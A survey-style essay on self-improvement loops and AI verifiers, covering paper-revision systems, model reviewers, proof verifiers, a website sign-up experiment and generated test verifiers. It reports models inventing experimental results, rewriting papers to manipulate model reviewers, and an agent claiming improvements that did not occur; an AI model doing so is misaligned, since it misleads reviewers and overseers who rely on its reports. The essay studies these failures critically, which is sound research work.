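### APRES

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that changes only a paper's text and grades the result with a rubric that the system found by search. One language model proposed criteria, another scored papers on them, and a statistical model used the scores to predict how many citations each paper would have a year after publication. The search kept the criteria that gave the best predictions on a dataset of 26,707 conference submissions.

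Those predictions are hard to evaluate. With OpenAI's o3, they were off by 1.92 citations on average. The papers in the dataset averaged 2.07 citations, so predicting zero for every paper would have been off by only 2.07. The published figures are also inconsistent. The reported error from predicting the average for every paper is 5.3, but with an average of 2.07 that error could not exceed 4.14.

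In the revision loop, a reviewer model scores the paper on each criterion and writes feedback, and a writer model proposes edits. The instructions forbid changes to the results, and the system blocks edits to tables. The search runs for up to 120 steps and always returns to the best-scoring draft. With o3, borderline papers gained 3.33 points on the rubric, compared with 1.46 without the search. Some of that difference may be due to luck in the scores, as it may be when picking the best of 100 candidates.

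Zhao and colleagues used the same rubric to guide and grade the revisions, so the gain in score is weak evidence on its own. But they also ran a blind test with people who had, or were working towards, relevant PhDs. For each of 364 papers, three of these people compared the original and revised versions, and the majority preferred the revised version in 287 cases (79%). The revised versions received 74% of the individual votes.

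People also preferred the revised papers, so a quirk of the model judge cannot explain that result. But these readers chose the version that seemed better and did not check each claim against the experiments. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the writer model may have introduced subtle errors, such as a method description that no longer matches what the researchers did. A reader could easily prefer the smoother version without noticing such errors.

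### AppliedScientist

In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let the writer model change the research as well as the text by editing the code, adding comparisons and running experiments. They tested this on 30 ICLR submissions with public code. The conference had rejected 25 of them and narrowly accepted five.

In the main version, the conference's human reviews guide the first revision. The system's own model reviewer guides the next four and grades every draft. The writer keeps all its earlier work and sees the reviewer's grades, but the reviewer sees only the current manuscript and any related papers it finds. Pan and colleagues' essay experiment suggested this precaution.

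The reviewer's average grade rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. The average from Stanford Reviewer, a separate model-based system whose comments the writer never saw, rose from 5.50 to 6.15. No human graded the revised papers.

Both comparisons use the best of five revisions, which inflates the gain. If a reviewer's grades for an unchanged paper varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of five grades would average 1.16 points above that paper's mean grade. The gain under the system's own reviewer was also 1.16 points. The match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how much selection alone could contribute.

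Vats and colleagues list every grade for ten randomly chosen papers, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Version | Average grade from the system's own reviewer |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Revision 1 | 5.0 |
| Revision 2 | 5.1 |
| Revision 3 | 5.8 |
| Revision 4 | 5.7 |
| Revision 5 | 5.8 |
| Best of the five revisions | 6.6 |

The final drafts gained 0.5 points, while the best drafts gained 1.3. Grades also varied widely. One paper started with a 7, then received 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7. Later drafts did score higher on average, so the revisions probably had some effect, but a smaller one than the headline gain.

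Vats and colleagues also had the writer revise papers using the same general self-review prompt in every round. The papers' grades rose less than when the writer received the reviewer's comments. The comments may have been useful, or they may have revealed what the reviewer grades highly. Stanford Reviewer's grades might have helped separate these explanations, but Vats and colleagues did not use it on the self-revised papers.

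The pattern of improvements is more encouraging. AppliedScientist resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only two of 18 in the idea itself, though these counts also appear to rely on the model reviewer. The writer was not allowed to replace a paper's central contribution, so it could do little about a lack of novelty except describe the idea more favourably. That rarely satisfied the reviewer, which is mild evidence that the reviewer did not simply reward confident wording.

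One revised paper is an example of a real improvement. The original described an attack that damages an image model's output when a small patch appears in the input. The revision added that the patch also covers a tenth of the image, which would harm the output even without an attack. In one test, quality fell by 76.4%, with 30.4 percentage points due to the covering and the other 46.0 due to the attack. The model reviewer praised this correction, which made the original result less impressive.

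### How independent is a second model reviewer?

Vats and colleagues take the higher Stanford grades as a sign of real gains in quality, not just adaptation to one reviewer. The writer never received Stanford Reviewer's comments, so it could not have adapted to them directly. But if both reviewers reward the same features, a change that raises one reviewer's score will often raise the other's.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that model reviewers have similar preferences. On 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with scores from people. Human reviewers agreed with each other about as little, with a correlation of 0.14 between two reviewers of the same paper.

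If models and people all judged the same underlying quality and made independent errors, the correlation between a model and a person should be about

√(0.49 × 0.14) = 0.26.

The lower observed figure suggests that the two models share some preferences that people don't, though 60 papers provide only weak evidence. GPT-5.1 on its own reached 0.26, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.12.

Two models from different companies can both miss an invented result if they read only the manuscript. A reviewer with access to the code and the 100 dates would check the parser paper better than several more reviewers who read only the text.

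### Papers with invented results

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics as 100 real ICLR submissions. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1, supplied the research ideas and also graded both sets of papers, playing all the roles in a simulated conference review. The simulation accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6.

| | Human-written papers | Model-written papers |
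|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Scored higher than the other paper on the same topic | 26% | 66% |

The difference in average scores was only 0.28 points, but with averages so close to the threshold, it produced a large difference in acceptances.

The model wrote its papers without running the experiments, which would have taken too long, and reported results it had predicted instead. The simulation accepted 78% of these papers, even though all their results were invented. The reviewer had no code or data to check, but many reviewers in revision loops don't either.

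Li and colleagues then had a model revise the rejected papers in response to the reviews, again without experiments. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 model-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written ones. The simulation had accepted all the model-written papers after two rounds of revision, but was still rejecting 5% of the human-written ones after five.

Some of this gain would probably have appeared without any revision. These papers were in the group because DeepSeek-R1 had given them low scores, and an unusually harsh score tends to be followed by a higher one. Other models had played no part in choosing the papers, and their scores for the model-written ones rose less:

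| Reviewer | Original | Revised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

Li and colleagues also had two people judge the 15 pairs in which the reviewer most favoured the model-written paper, without telling them who wrote which. The judges preferred the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgements (56.7%) and the model-written one in 10 (33.3%), and called the rest ties. That difference could be chance, and choosing the pairs with the widest gaps favours cases where the reviewer was wrong. Still, the judges did not share the reviewer's strong preference for the model-written papers.

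After the model-written papers were revised, the model reviewer dropped 117 of its original objections. In a second check, two of the study's authors compared the relevant passages and agreed that 81 of them (69%) had improved. They did not agree on an improvement in the other 36. The paper reports the success rate as 81 of 174, a total that includes objections the reviewer repeated, but its own counts add up to 194.

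Wording alone also affected scores. Li and colleagues had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, aiming to change the phrasing but not the content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94.

### One automated rewrite

Baumann and colleagues more directly tested the effect of rewriting. They gave a language model each of the 60 ICLR 2026 papers with a model-written review, and had it rewrite the paper once. The rewriting model could not run experiments, and each rewrite cost about $0.25.

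The experiment used four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewer models, for a total of 24 conditions. The reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every condition. One prompt told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer, so the average reflects more than ordinary revision, but the other prompts raised scores too.

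The gains appeared with reviewers from both OpenAI and Anthropic. They tended to be larger with GPT reviewers, perhaps because of self-preference, since GPT models did all the rewriting. These gains matter for interpreting AppliedScientist, whose revisions raised Stanford Reviewer scores by 0.65 points. The papers and scales differ, but an increase of roughly that size evidently doesn't require new research.

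Baumann and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the content did not improve. The first is a count of the words that changed:

| Type of word | Added per paper | Removed per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging, such as "may" or "suggests" | 52.4 | 29.4 |
| Emphasis, such as "strong" or "robust" | 33.5 | 23.0 |
| Common academic filler, such as "novel" or "framework" | 218.9 | 223.7 |

The counts show that the style changed, but they don't rule out changes in content. Some of the hedging may have made the papers more accurate. If the parser paper said its method "works for any office", changing this to "may work for other offices" would be a correction.

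The other evidence is stronger but covers only five papers, which Baumann and colleagues chose at random from those that had gained at least one point. Most of the changes they found were stylistic. Of the more substantial additions, one reported accuracy figures from a made-up experiment, and another stated a new theorem without a proof. The only addition they thought had some merit was a section on the societal impact of a method for making deepfakes. In some of these papers, the score rose while the content got worse. Five papers with large gains can't show how often this happens, and nobody had human reviewers grade all 60 rewrites.

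These rewrites were mostly attempts to satisfy a reviewer's criticisms. Baumann and colleagues also cite studies in which researchers deliberately misled model reviewers into giving higher scores.

### Telling clarity from flattery

Some of these gains may be deserved, because a reviewer can't properly judge a method it can't follow. A clear account of a sound experiment should score higher than a confusing one. Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make papers more readable. They object that their rewrites had no human oversight and added no experiments, and that widespread rewriting would make papers more alike. These objections justify caution but don't settle whether a particular score increase was earned.

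The grades that rise after a revision can help show whether the paper improved or only its score. Suppose a revised parser paper has the same evidence and makes the same claim, that the parser read 92 of 100 London dates correctly, but its soundness grade rises from 2 to 3 out of 4. Clearer writing could justify a higher presentation grade, but soundness depends on whether the evidence supports the claims. The higher soundness grade is deserved only if the reviewer misunderstood the original, perhaps by missing a sentence that said the dates were new to the parser. Otherwise, the new wording probably swayed the reviewer.

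A builder could combine several checks of this kind:

| Check | What clearer writing should do | What flattery would do |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every claim and number with the experiment records | Keep them the same or make them more accurate | Strengthen claims or add results that have no source |
| Grade soundness and presentation separately | Raise presentation, and raise soundness only where the reviewer had misread something | Raise soundness with the same claims and evidence |
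| Ask people factual questions about the method | Produce more correct answers | Produce no more correct answers |
| Plant the same error in both versions | Make the error at least as easy to find | Make the error harder to find |
| Revise a paper with a known serious flaw | Make the flaw easier to see, which may lower the grade | Raise the grade anyway |

The last check is useful because clarity and flattery should have different effects on a bad paper. APRES includes a rough version of this check. With o3, papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected gained 2.98 points, nearly as much as the 3.33 for borderline papers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rejected papers gained 3.34 points, more than the 2.86 for borderline papers. The rubric may reward polish regardless of substance, or the rejected papers may have been badly written and had more room to improve.

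None of these studies ran the full set of checks. APRES ran the blind human comparison but did not audit the claims, while Baumann and colleagues inspected the claims in only five papers. AppliedScientist's reviewer grades soundness and presentation separately, but the paper reports gains only in the overall grade.

### When the original authors grade the papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. It could get reviews from three outside reviewing tools and from a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version.

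Both authors rejected the agents' papers. A paper on the personas that language models adopt received 2 out of 6, and one on detecting changes in a tabular model's input data received 1. The agents had handled the engineering well and run hundreds of experiments, but they gave up on their more ambitious ideas after small tests. One author objected that a few failed attempts could not support the paper's claim that no method of that kind would work.

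Unlike the rewrites that Baumann and colleagues inspected, these papers did not get approval from their main reviewer. The separate copy of the model never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. Its reviews made many of the same criticisms as the human experts, such as that the traits tested in the personas paper looked hand-picked. But the reviews listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight.

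The agents usually responded to criticism of their methods by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This made the papers more honest but did not improve the research or make the papers clearer. The author who graded the personas paper called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", even though the agents had already rewritten both papers for readability at the researchers' request. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking and noted that the agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments failed to support them.

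Stanford Reviewer, the outside grader for AppliedScientist, was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports, which shows the risk of letting an agent choose which of several reviewers to believe. The leniency doesn't undermine AppliedScientist's comparison of drafts, because a constant bonus cancels out.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The graders may also have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the papers and because they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The experiment cannot show that the model's self-reviews were accurate, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

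## When can a loop do without an external verifier?

There are three main views on when a loop can do without an external verifier. The optimistic view is that checking an answer is easier than producing it, so a model can improve by keeping whatever passes its own checks. The sceptical view is that a score must draw on something outside the model's text, however good the judge is. The middle view is that a loop can mostly score itself, as long as a small amount of outside evidence keeps the score accurate. Some good evidence supports each view, but for different kinds of task.

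### The generation-verification gap

Some work is easier to check than to do. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every large network. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), language models learned to recognise valid routes accurately without being able to produce them.

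Researchers call the difference between how well a model checks and how well it produces the generation-verification gap. One way to measure it is to collect many answers from a model, discard those that the model judges wrong, and see how much the accuracy rises:

gap = P(correct | pass) − *p*.

As before, *p* is the share of all answers that are right, but "pass" now means that the model accepted its own answer. In the earlier example, where tests raised the share of correct programs from 50% to 82%, the gap would be 32 points. A model that accepts 90% of its right answers has a gap of zero if it also accepts 90% of its wrong ones.

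The gap depends on the model as well as the task. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found no positive gap in small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B with nearly any verification method, although these models got a fair share of answers right. Medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. With some verification methods, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute, but the absolute gap did not.

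Factual questions are a harder case, because rereading an answer doesn't supply knowledge that the model lacks. One evaluation of Qwen-2 found no gap between generation and verification on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes the conclusion that facts have no such gap, and attributes the result to facts with high coverage. It also cites work in which models could generate things they could not reliably verify, so they can be better at generating than at verifying.

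A loop may also stop improving once its model generates answers as well as it verifies them. *The Future of Facts* describes a theory called sharpening, in which repeated self-improvement makes these two abilities converge. Once the model produces only answers that pass its own checks, the checks can't be used to select among them, and further progress needs a better verifier.

### Self-correction without feedback

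An influential early test did not support the optimistic answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the models decided whether to change an answer. In another, the process stopped as soon as an answer matched the true label. The tests included GSM8K (school maths problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

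| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds alone | With true labels deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the labels, the models often changed right answers to wrong ones, a mistake the labels had made impossible. Labels also show when an answer is wrong, so a model can try a different one. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that started at 75.8% and guessed at random among the remaining options whenever it was wrong would reach 87.9% after two more attempts. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with the labels, so they could account for most of its gain. Some earlier successes, including Reflexion's results on question answering, had relied on such labels.

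Self-Refine's gain on one writing task came instead from instructions in the feedback prompt that were missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. They also compared majority voting with a form of self-criticism in which copies of the model debated one another. With nine responses per question on GSM8K, voting scored 88.2% and debate scored 83.0%.

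These models are three years old, but newer work supports part of the finding. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that self-verification brought little gain on any type of task, and that models often favoured solutions resembling their own reasoning. Stronger models were less useful for verifying their own work and more useful for verifying work from other model families. These results don't directly contradict *Mind the Gap*, which used different models and measures, but they give little reason to expect the problem to disappear with scale.

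A builder could therefore use a judge from another model family. That should help with mistakes that only one family makes, but not with the many mistakes that strong judges from different companies share.

### A verifier for mathematical proofs

The best case for a self-made score comes from mathematics, because the text of a proof contains all the evidence a judge needs. Proof assistants such as Lean can guarantee that a proof is correct, but only if it is written in a formal language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs written in ordinary language.

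The training did not start from the model's own opinion:

1. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a model write proofs.
2. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions received 0.5, and a fatally flawed one received 0.
3. The verifier read a proof, listed its faults and gave a score. Training rewarded it with 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is its score and *s* is the mathematicians' score.
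4. That reward ignored the list of faults, so a verifier could score a bad proof correctly while inventing the reason. Mathematicians therefore graded the verifier's written analyses as well, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from those grades.
5. Further training multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

The verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before, and the average grade of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier gave those grades itself, so they are weaker evidence than new grades from mathematicians would be.

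The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof writer, which had to assess each of its own proofs. With the required format, the reward was

*R* = 0.76*v* + 0.24 × (1 − |*g* − *v*|) × *m*.

Here *v* is the verifier's score for the proof, *g* is the writer's own score, and *m* is the grade for the writer's analysis of its proof. A writer that gives a worthless proof a perfect score earns 0. If it gives the same proof a 0 and explains the fault accurately, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

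This rewards honest self-assessment only when the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a 1, the model that wrote the proof earns 0.76 if it reports the error and gives its own proof a 0, but it can earn 1 if it gives it a 1.

As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. To label a proof automatically, the system ran several independent analyses and had the meta-verifier check any faults they reported. If enough analyses gave the lowest score for valid reasons, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a valid fault, the proof received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' labels.

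Repeated checks work well for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 30% chance of finding a fault, eight analyses will all miss it about 6% of the time, and 64 almost never will. But a fault that the verifier never detects will be missed however many analyses are run, and the automatic process then labels the proof as perfect.

For the hardest problems, the final system kept a pool of proofs, ran 64 checks on each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs:

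| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The system scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam contest, where the highest human score was 90. Its proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and it usually found real faults in its proofs of the others. The score from these checks therefore remained informative even after heavy selection, although 24 contest problems are too few to measure a low false-pass rate.

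This is strong evidence that a model can learn to judge its own work, but not that it can do so unaided. Before this training, a model that had to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Training on the experts' labels improved its judgment, and the later rounds of automatic labelling built on those labels.

### When the evidence is outside the text

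Unlike the correctness of a proof, a web page's success in attracting customers cannot be judged by inspecting the page. Park and Choi built an experiment around this difference. An agent edited a small website to get more visitors to sign up. It could change the landing page, the marketing text and the number of sign-up steps.

The true measure came from simulated users, whose chance of signing up depended on the page's size, the number of steps, the length of the text, and whether there was a clear call to action. The simulator ran on a separate network, and Park and Choi confirmed before every run that the agent could not reach it. The same simulated users visited each version within a run, so chance differences between groups of visitors could not affect the comparison.

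In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and something decided whether to keep it. If the change was rejected, the site returned to its last accepted version. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding:

- The loop trusted the agent's claim that the change was an improvement.
- A stronger model judged the change. It saw the complete files, the edits and its own earlier verdicts, but not the sign-up numbers. Its prompt asked for evidence, told it to reject by default, and warned that attractive additions could make the page worse.
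- The loop kept a change only if the simulated users signed up more often.

Each method had three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but 30 (56%) brought none.

| What decided | Changes accepted, of 18 | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Real improvements rejected | Average sign-ups at the peak | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
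| The agent's own claim | 18 | 10 (56%) | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| The stronger model judge | 9 | 4 (44%) | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulated users | 8 | 0, by definition | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All the sites started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups, and every method achieved the large early gains. In one run that trusted the agent, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles as the agent removed steps and added a clear call to action. The agent then added social proof, an email box and a customer's testimonial, claiming that each would help, but sign-ups fell to 91.

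The judge was only slightly more reliable than the agent's claims. Real improvements made up 44% of the 18 changes it reviewed and 56% of those it accepted, a difference that could easily be chance with so few changes. It accepted a redesigned heading with a list of benefits that reduced sign-ups by 23, and it rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16. Its reasons were plausible in each case, but it couldn't tell from the files how users would react to the page's length.

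Park and Choi also ran a task where success could be checked in the files. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. Every evaluator received this list. The same judge made no errors, while half the changes accepted on the agent's word brought no gain. A competent judge therefore seems to be enough when it can check the evidence, but an agent's bare claim isn't enough even in that case.

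The two tasks differ in more than where the evidence is. On the second task, the judge also knew exactly what counted as success. On the sign-up pages, it didn't know how users respond. A judge with the simulator's formula could have scored those pages from their files too, but for a real website, somebody has to measure how users respond.

The experiment is a pilot by two independent researchers. It used one agent model and one simulated website, and the judge's 44% is four changes out of nine. Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error after drafting the plan. They had meant to count accepted changes with exactly zero effect, but every bad change the loops accepted on this task reduced sign-ups, so every method had an error rate of zero by that definition. Counting losses as errors is sensible, but revising the definition is another reason to treat the result as exploratory.

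A sceptic could also object that Park and Choi designed their simulator so that plausible additions do harm. They reply that the same often happens in real website experiments, where about two-thirds of experts' ideas bring no benefit or make the measured outcome worse. They claim only that the problem exists, not that it will be as large elsewhere.

An outside measure is still a proxy, and a loop can optimise it at the expense of something nobody measured. When the agent removed the email verification step, for example, the simulator counted seven more sign-ups, but the judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. Many businesses would consider that the right decision.

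Even so, the signal from outside can be very simple. In three further runs, the agent saw whether the loop had accepted each change but no numbers. The final average was 110.0 sign-ups, nearly the same as the 113.0 with full feedback.

### How much outside evidence is enough?

Measuring every candidate may be too slow or expensive, so a builder may want to check only a few. Suppose a share *w* of the candidates that a loop accepts are wrong. The probability that *n* randomly chosen ones all turn out to be right is

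(1 − *w*)^*n*.

A few checks can expose a bad score. If *w* is 44%, as for the judge in the sign-up experiment, five checks would miss the problem about 6% of the time, and ten would miss it 0.3% of the time.

Showing that a score is good takes many more checks. If ten checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Thirty clean checks lower this limit to about 10%, and 300 lower it to 1%. The result also applies only to the candidates the loop was producing at the time. The error rate can rise as selection continues, so the builder has to draw new samples.

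Outside evidence can help more if a loop uses it to improve the score as well as to test it. In ZeroCoder, for instance, ten labelled problems were enough to choose better settings for a selector. Two recent systems use outside information to help an agent write a verifier for a new task and to choose a judge for open-ended work.

### Veritas

Zhang and colleagues propose Veritas, a system for tasks that come without a test. A coding agent reads the task and the starting state of its environment, then writes a program that will later grade other agents' attempts as pass or fail. The agent has no reference solution or attempts to work from, because none exist yet.

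Zhang and colleagues give the agent three kinds of help:

- A list of the evidence that the verifier will be able to read. If a database shows whether something happened, the database overrules what the agent said about it.
- A library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service, for requirements that a task leaves unstated.
- Nine principles for writing the checks, such as judging outcomes instead of methods and accepting correct answers in any form.

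They compared the resulting verdicts with the official ones, after removing tasks and attempts on which the official verifier seemed unreliable. Their measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. They count a missing verdict as a wrong one. All the agents in this comparison used the same language model, GLM-5.2.

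| Benchmark | Tasks | Best of seven agents without the help | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | 58 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 138 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line work | 33 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science, scientific computing | 39 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

If half the official verdicts were passes, a kappa of 0.787 would mean agreement on 89% of attempts, and 0.465 would mean agreement on 73%. The lower figures may be the better guide to new tasks, because Zhang and colleagues developed Veritas on the customer-service and software tasks in the table and added the other two benchmarks after finalizing the design.

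In one scientific task, a program had to locate damage on a plate. An agent without the extra help wrote a verifier that checked only the program's interface, so it accepted a placeholder that always gave the centre of the plate. The verifier from Veritas put damage at known points and rejected the placeholder.

The generated verifiers mostly erred by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A verifier that rejects most correct work can leave a loop with little to learn from. More information sometimes made the verifiers even stricter. On the customer-service tasks, kappa fell from 0.787 to 0.250 without the nine principles, because the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts.

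Veritas needs no reference solution for a new task, but its design used a good deal of outside information. Its rule library draws on existing expert rubrics and on policies and test statements from τ²-bench itself. Zhang and colleagues also tried 32 changes to the system and kept the four that increased agreement with official verdicts. Two of those four affected the principles behind these results.

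Veritas doesn't always write better verifiers than ordinary coding agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, OpenAI's Codex wrote better verifiers than Veritas on all three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two.

Most of the attempts were also artificial, such as a reference solution, an empty attempt or a correct result with one damaged file. Real attempts may fail in subtler ways, especially after a loop has selected those that pass. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the verifiers inside a self-improvement loop, so agreement of 0.787 on fixed attempts doesn't show how well the verifiers would work in one.

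### A judge that changes with the work

Xu and colleagues address open-ended requests, which have no official verdict. In their draft-and-repair system, UCoE, a program accepts or rejects each repair by combining a language model's scores on several criteria.

UCoE chooses a judge using pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. It creates each pair by damaging one property of a response, for example by removing required content, adding an unsupported claim or inserting irrelevant material. The judge should then score the original higher. This resembles mutation testing, except that it damages text instead of code.

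UCoE ranks possible judges by their worst type of pair, using

capacity = ¼ × min(2*p*ⱼ − 1),

where *p*ⱼ is the share of pairs of type *j* on which the judge prefers the original. Suppose one judge is right on 95%, 90% and 40% of the three types, and another is right on 70% of each. The first has the higher average, 75%, but its capacity is −0.05, compared with 0.10 for the second. UCoE would choose the second, because a loop could exploit the first judge's weakness for irrelevant material.

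The system occasionally proposes new judges based on what happened in earlier tasks. A new judge replaces the old one only if it does better on its worst type of pair, wins more often than it loses on held-out pairs, and isn't much worse on any type.

Across six open-ended benchmarks, a grading model compared UCoE's responses with unrevised responses from the same base model. It preferred UCoE's responses 59.00% of the time with Qwen3-8B and 57.19% with Qwen3.8-27B, where 50% would mean no difference. When an ordinary model judge guided one revision, the grading model preferred the revised responses only 47.97% and 46.89% of the time, so these revisions made the responses slightly worse on average.

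These preferences need some caution because the grader, Qwen3.5-397B, also influenced some of the criteria used for the 27-billion-parameter model. UCoE derived those criteria by comparing the model's responses with Qwen3.5-397B's, so the revisions could have become more like the grader's own writing. The smaller model had no such overlap and gained slightly more, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the whole result.

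Tasks with objective answers are a better test. With Qwen3-8B, UCoE raised the average score on three such tasks from 36.06% to 38.48%. Instruction following rose from 30.00% to 34.67% and mathematics from 56.54% to 59.16%, but UCoE made no difference on code. With a different model, it solved 17 of 75 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 13 without revision. These gains are small, and the spreadsheet difference could be due to chance.

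The changing judge contributed little. On one benchmark, the full version of UCoE scored 58.30%, compared with 56.60% when the judge stayed fixed. It scored 56.70% when it started with a random judge instead of the best-ranked one. Most of the gain came from the repair, since the score fell to 50.80% without it.

UCoE ran without reference answers or human labels, but its judge used Qwen3.6-35B, and some of the criteria came from comparisons with a larger model's responses. For the 8-billion-parameter model, at least, this is partly a stronger model helping a weaker one. The damaged pairs also test a judge only on the faults that a person or model introduced, so it could do well on all the pairs and still reward a confident but mistaken argument.

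### What a self-made score can establish

A self-made score is most useful when the work contains the evidence needed to judge it and the judge has the correct criteria for success. In other cases, the score can still filter out obvious failures, and a modest outside check can catch some of the failures it misses.

| Type of task | What a self-made score can establish | Cheapest useful outside check |
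|---|---|---|
| Short function | The code runs and fits the model's reading of the task | A few correct answers from the user, such as 3 April for 03/04/2024 |
| Large program | Separate features work | A small hidden suite that combines features, though it covers only what its authors thought of |
| Task that changes records, such as a refund | The agent's account is consistent and mentions the required steps | A comparison of the database before and after |
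| Prompt scored by a model judge | The judge prefers the new output | A fixed rule for format and missing scores that the judge cannot overrule, and a few human grades |
| Proof in ordinary language | A well-trained verifier finds no fault after repeated checks | Expert grades for a sample, or a proof assistant if someone can state the theorem formally |
| Factual answer | The model gives the same answer consistently | Looking up a random sample in a reliable source |
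| Essay or advice | The text meets the listed requirements | A blind comparison by a few people |
| Web page meant to attract customers | The page has the required parts | A trial with users that returns only "better" or "not better" |
| Research paper | The text is clear and doesn't contradict itself | A comparison of its main claims with the code and experiment records |
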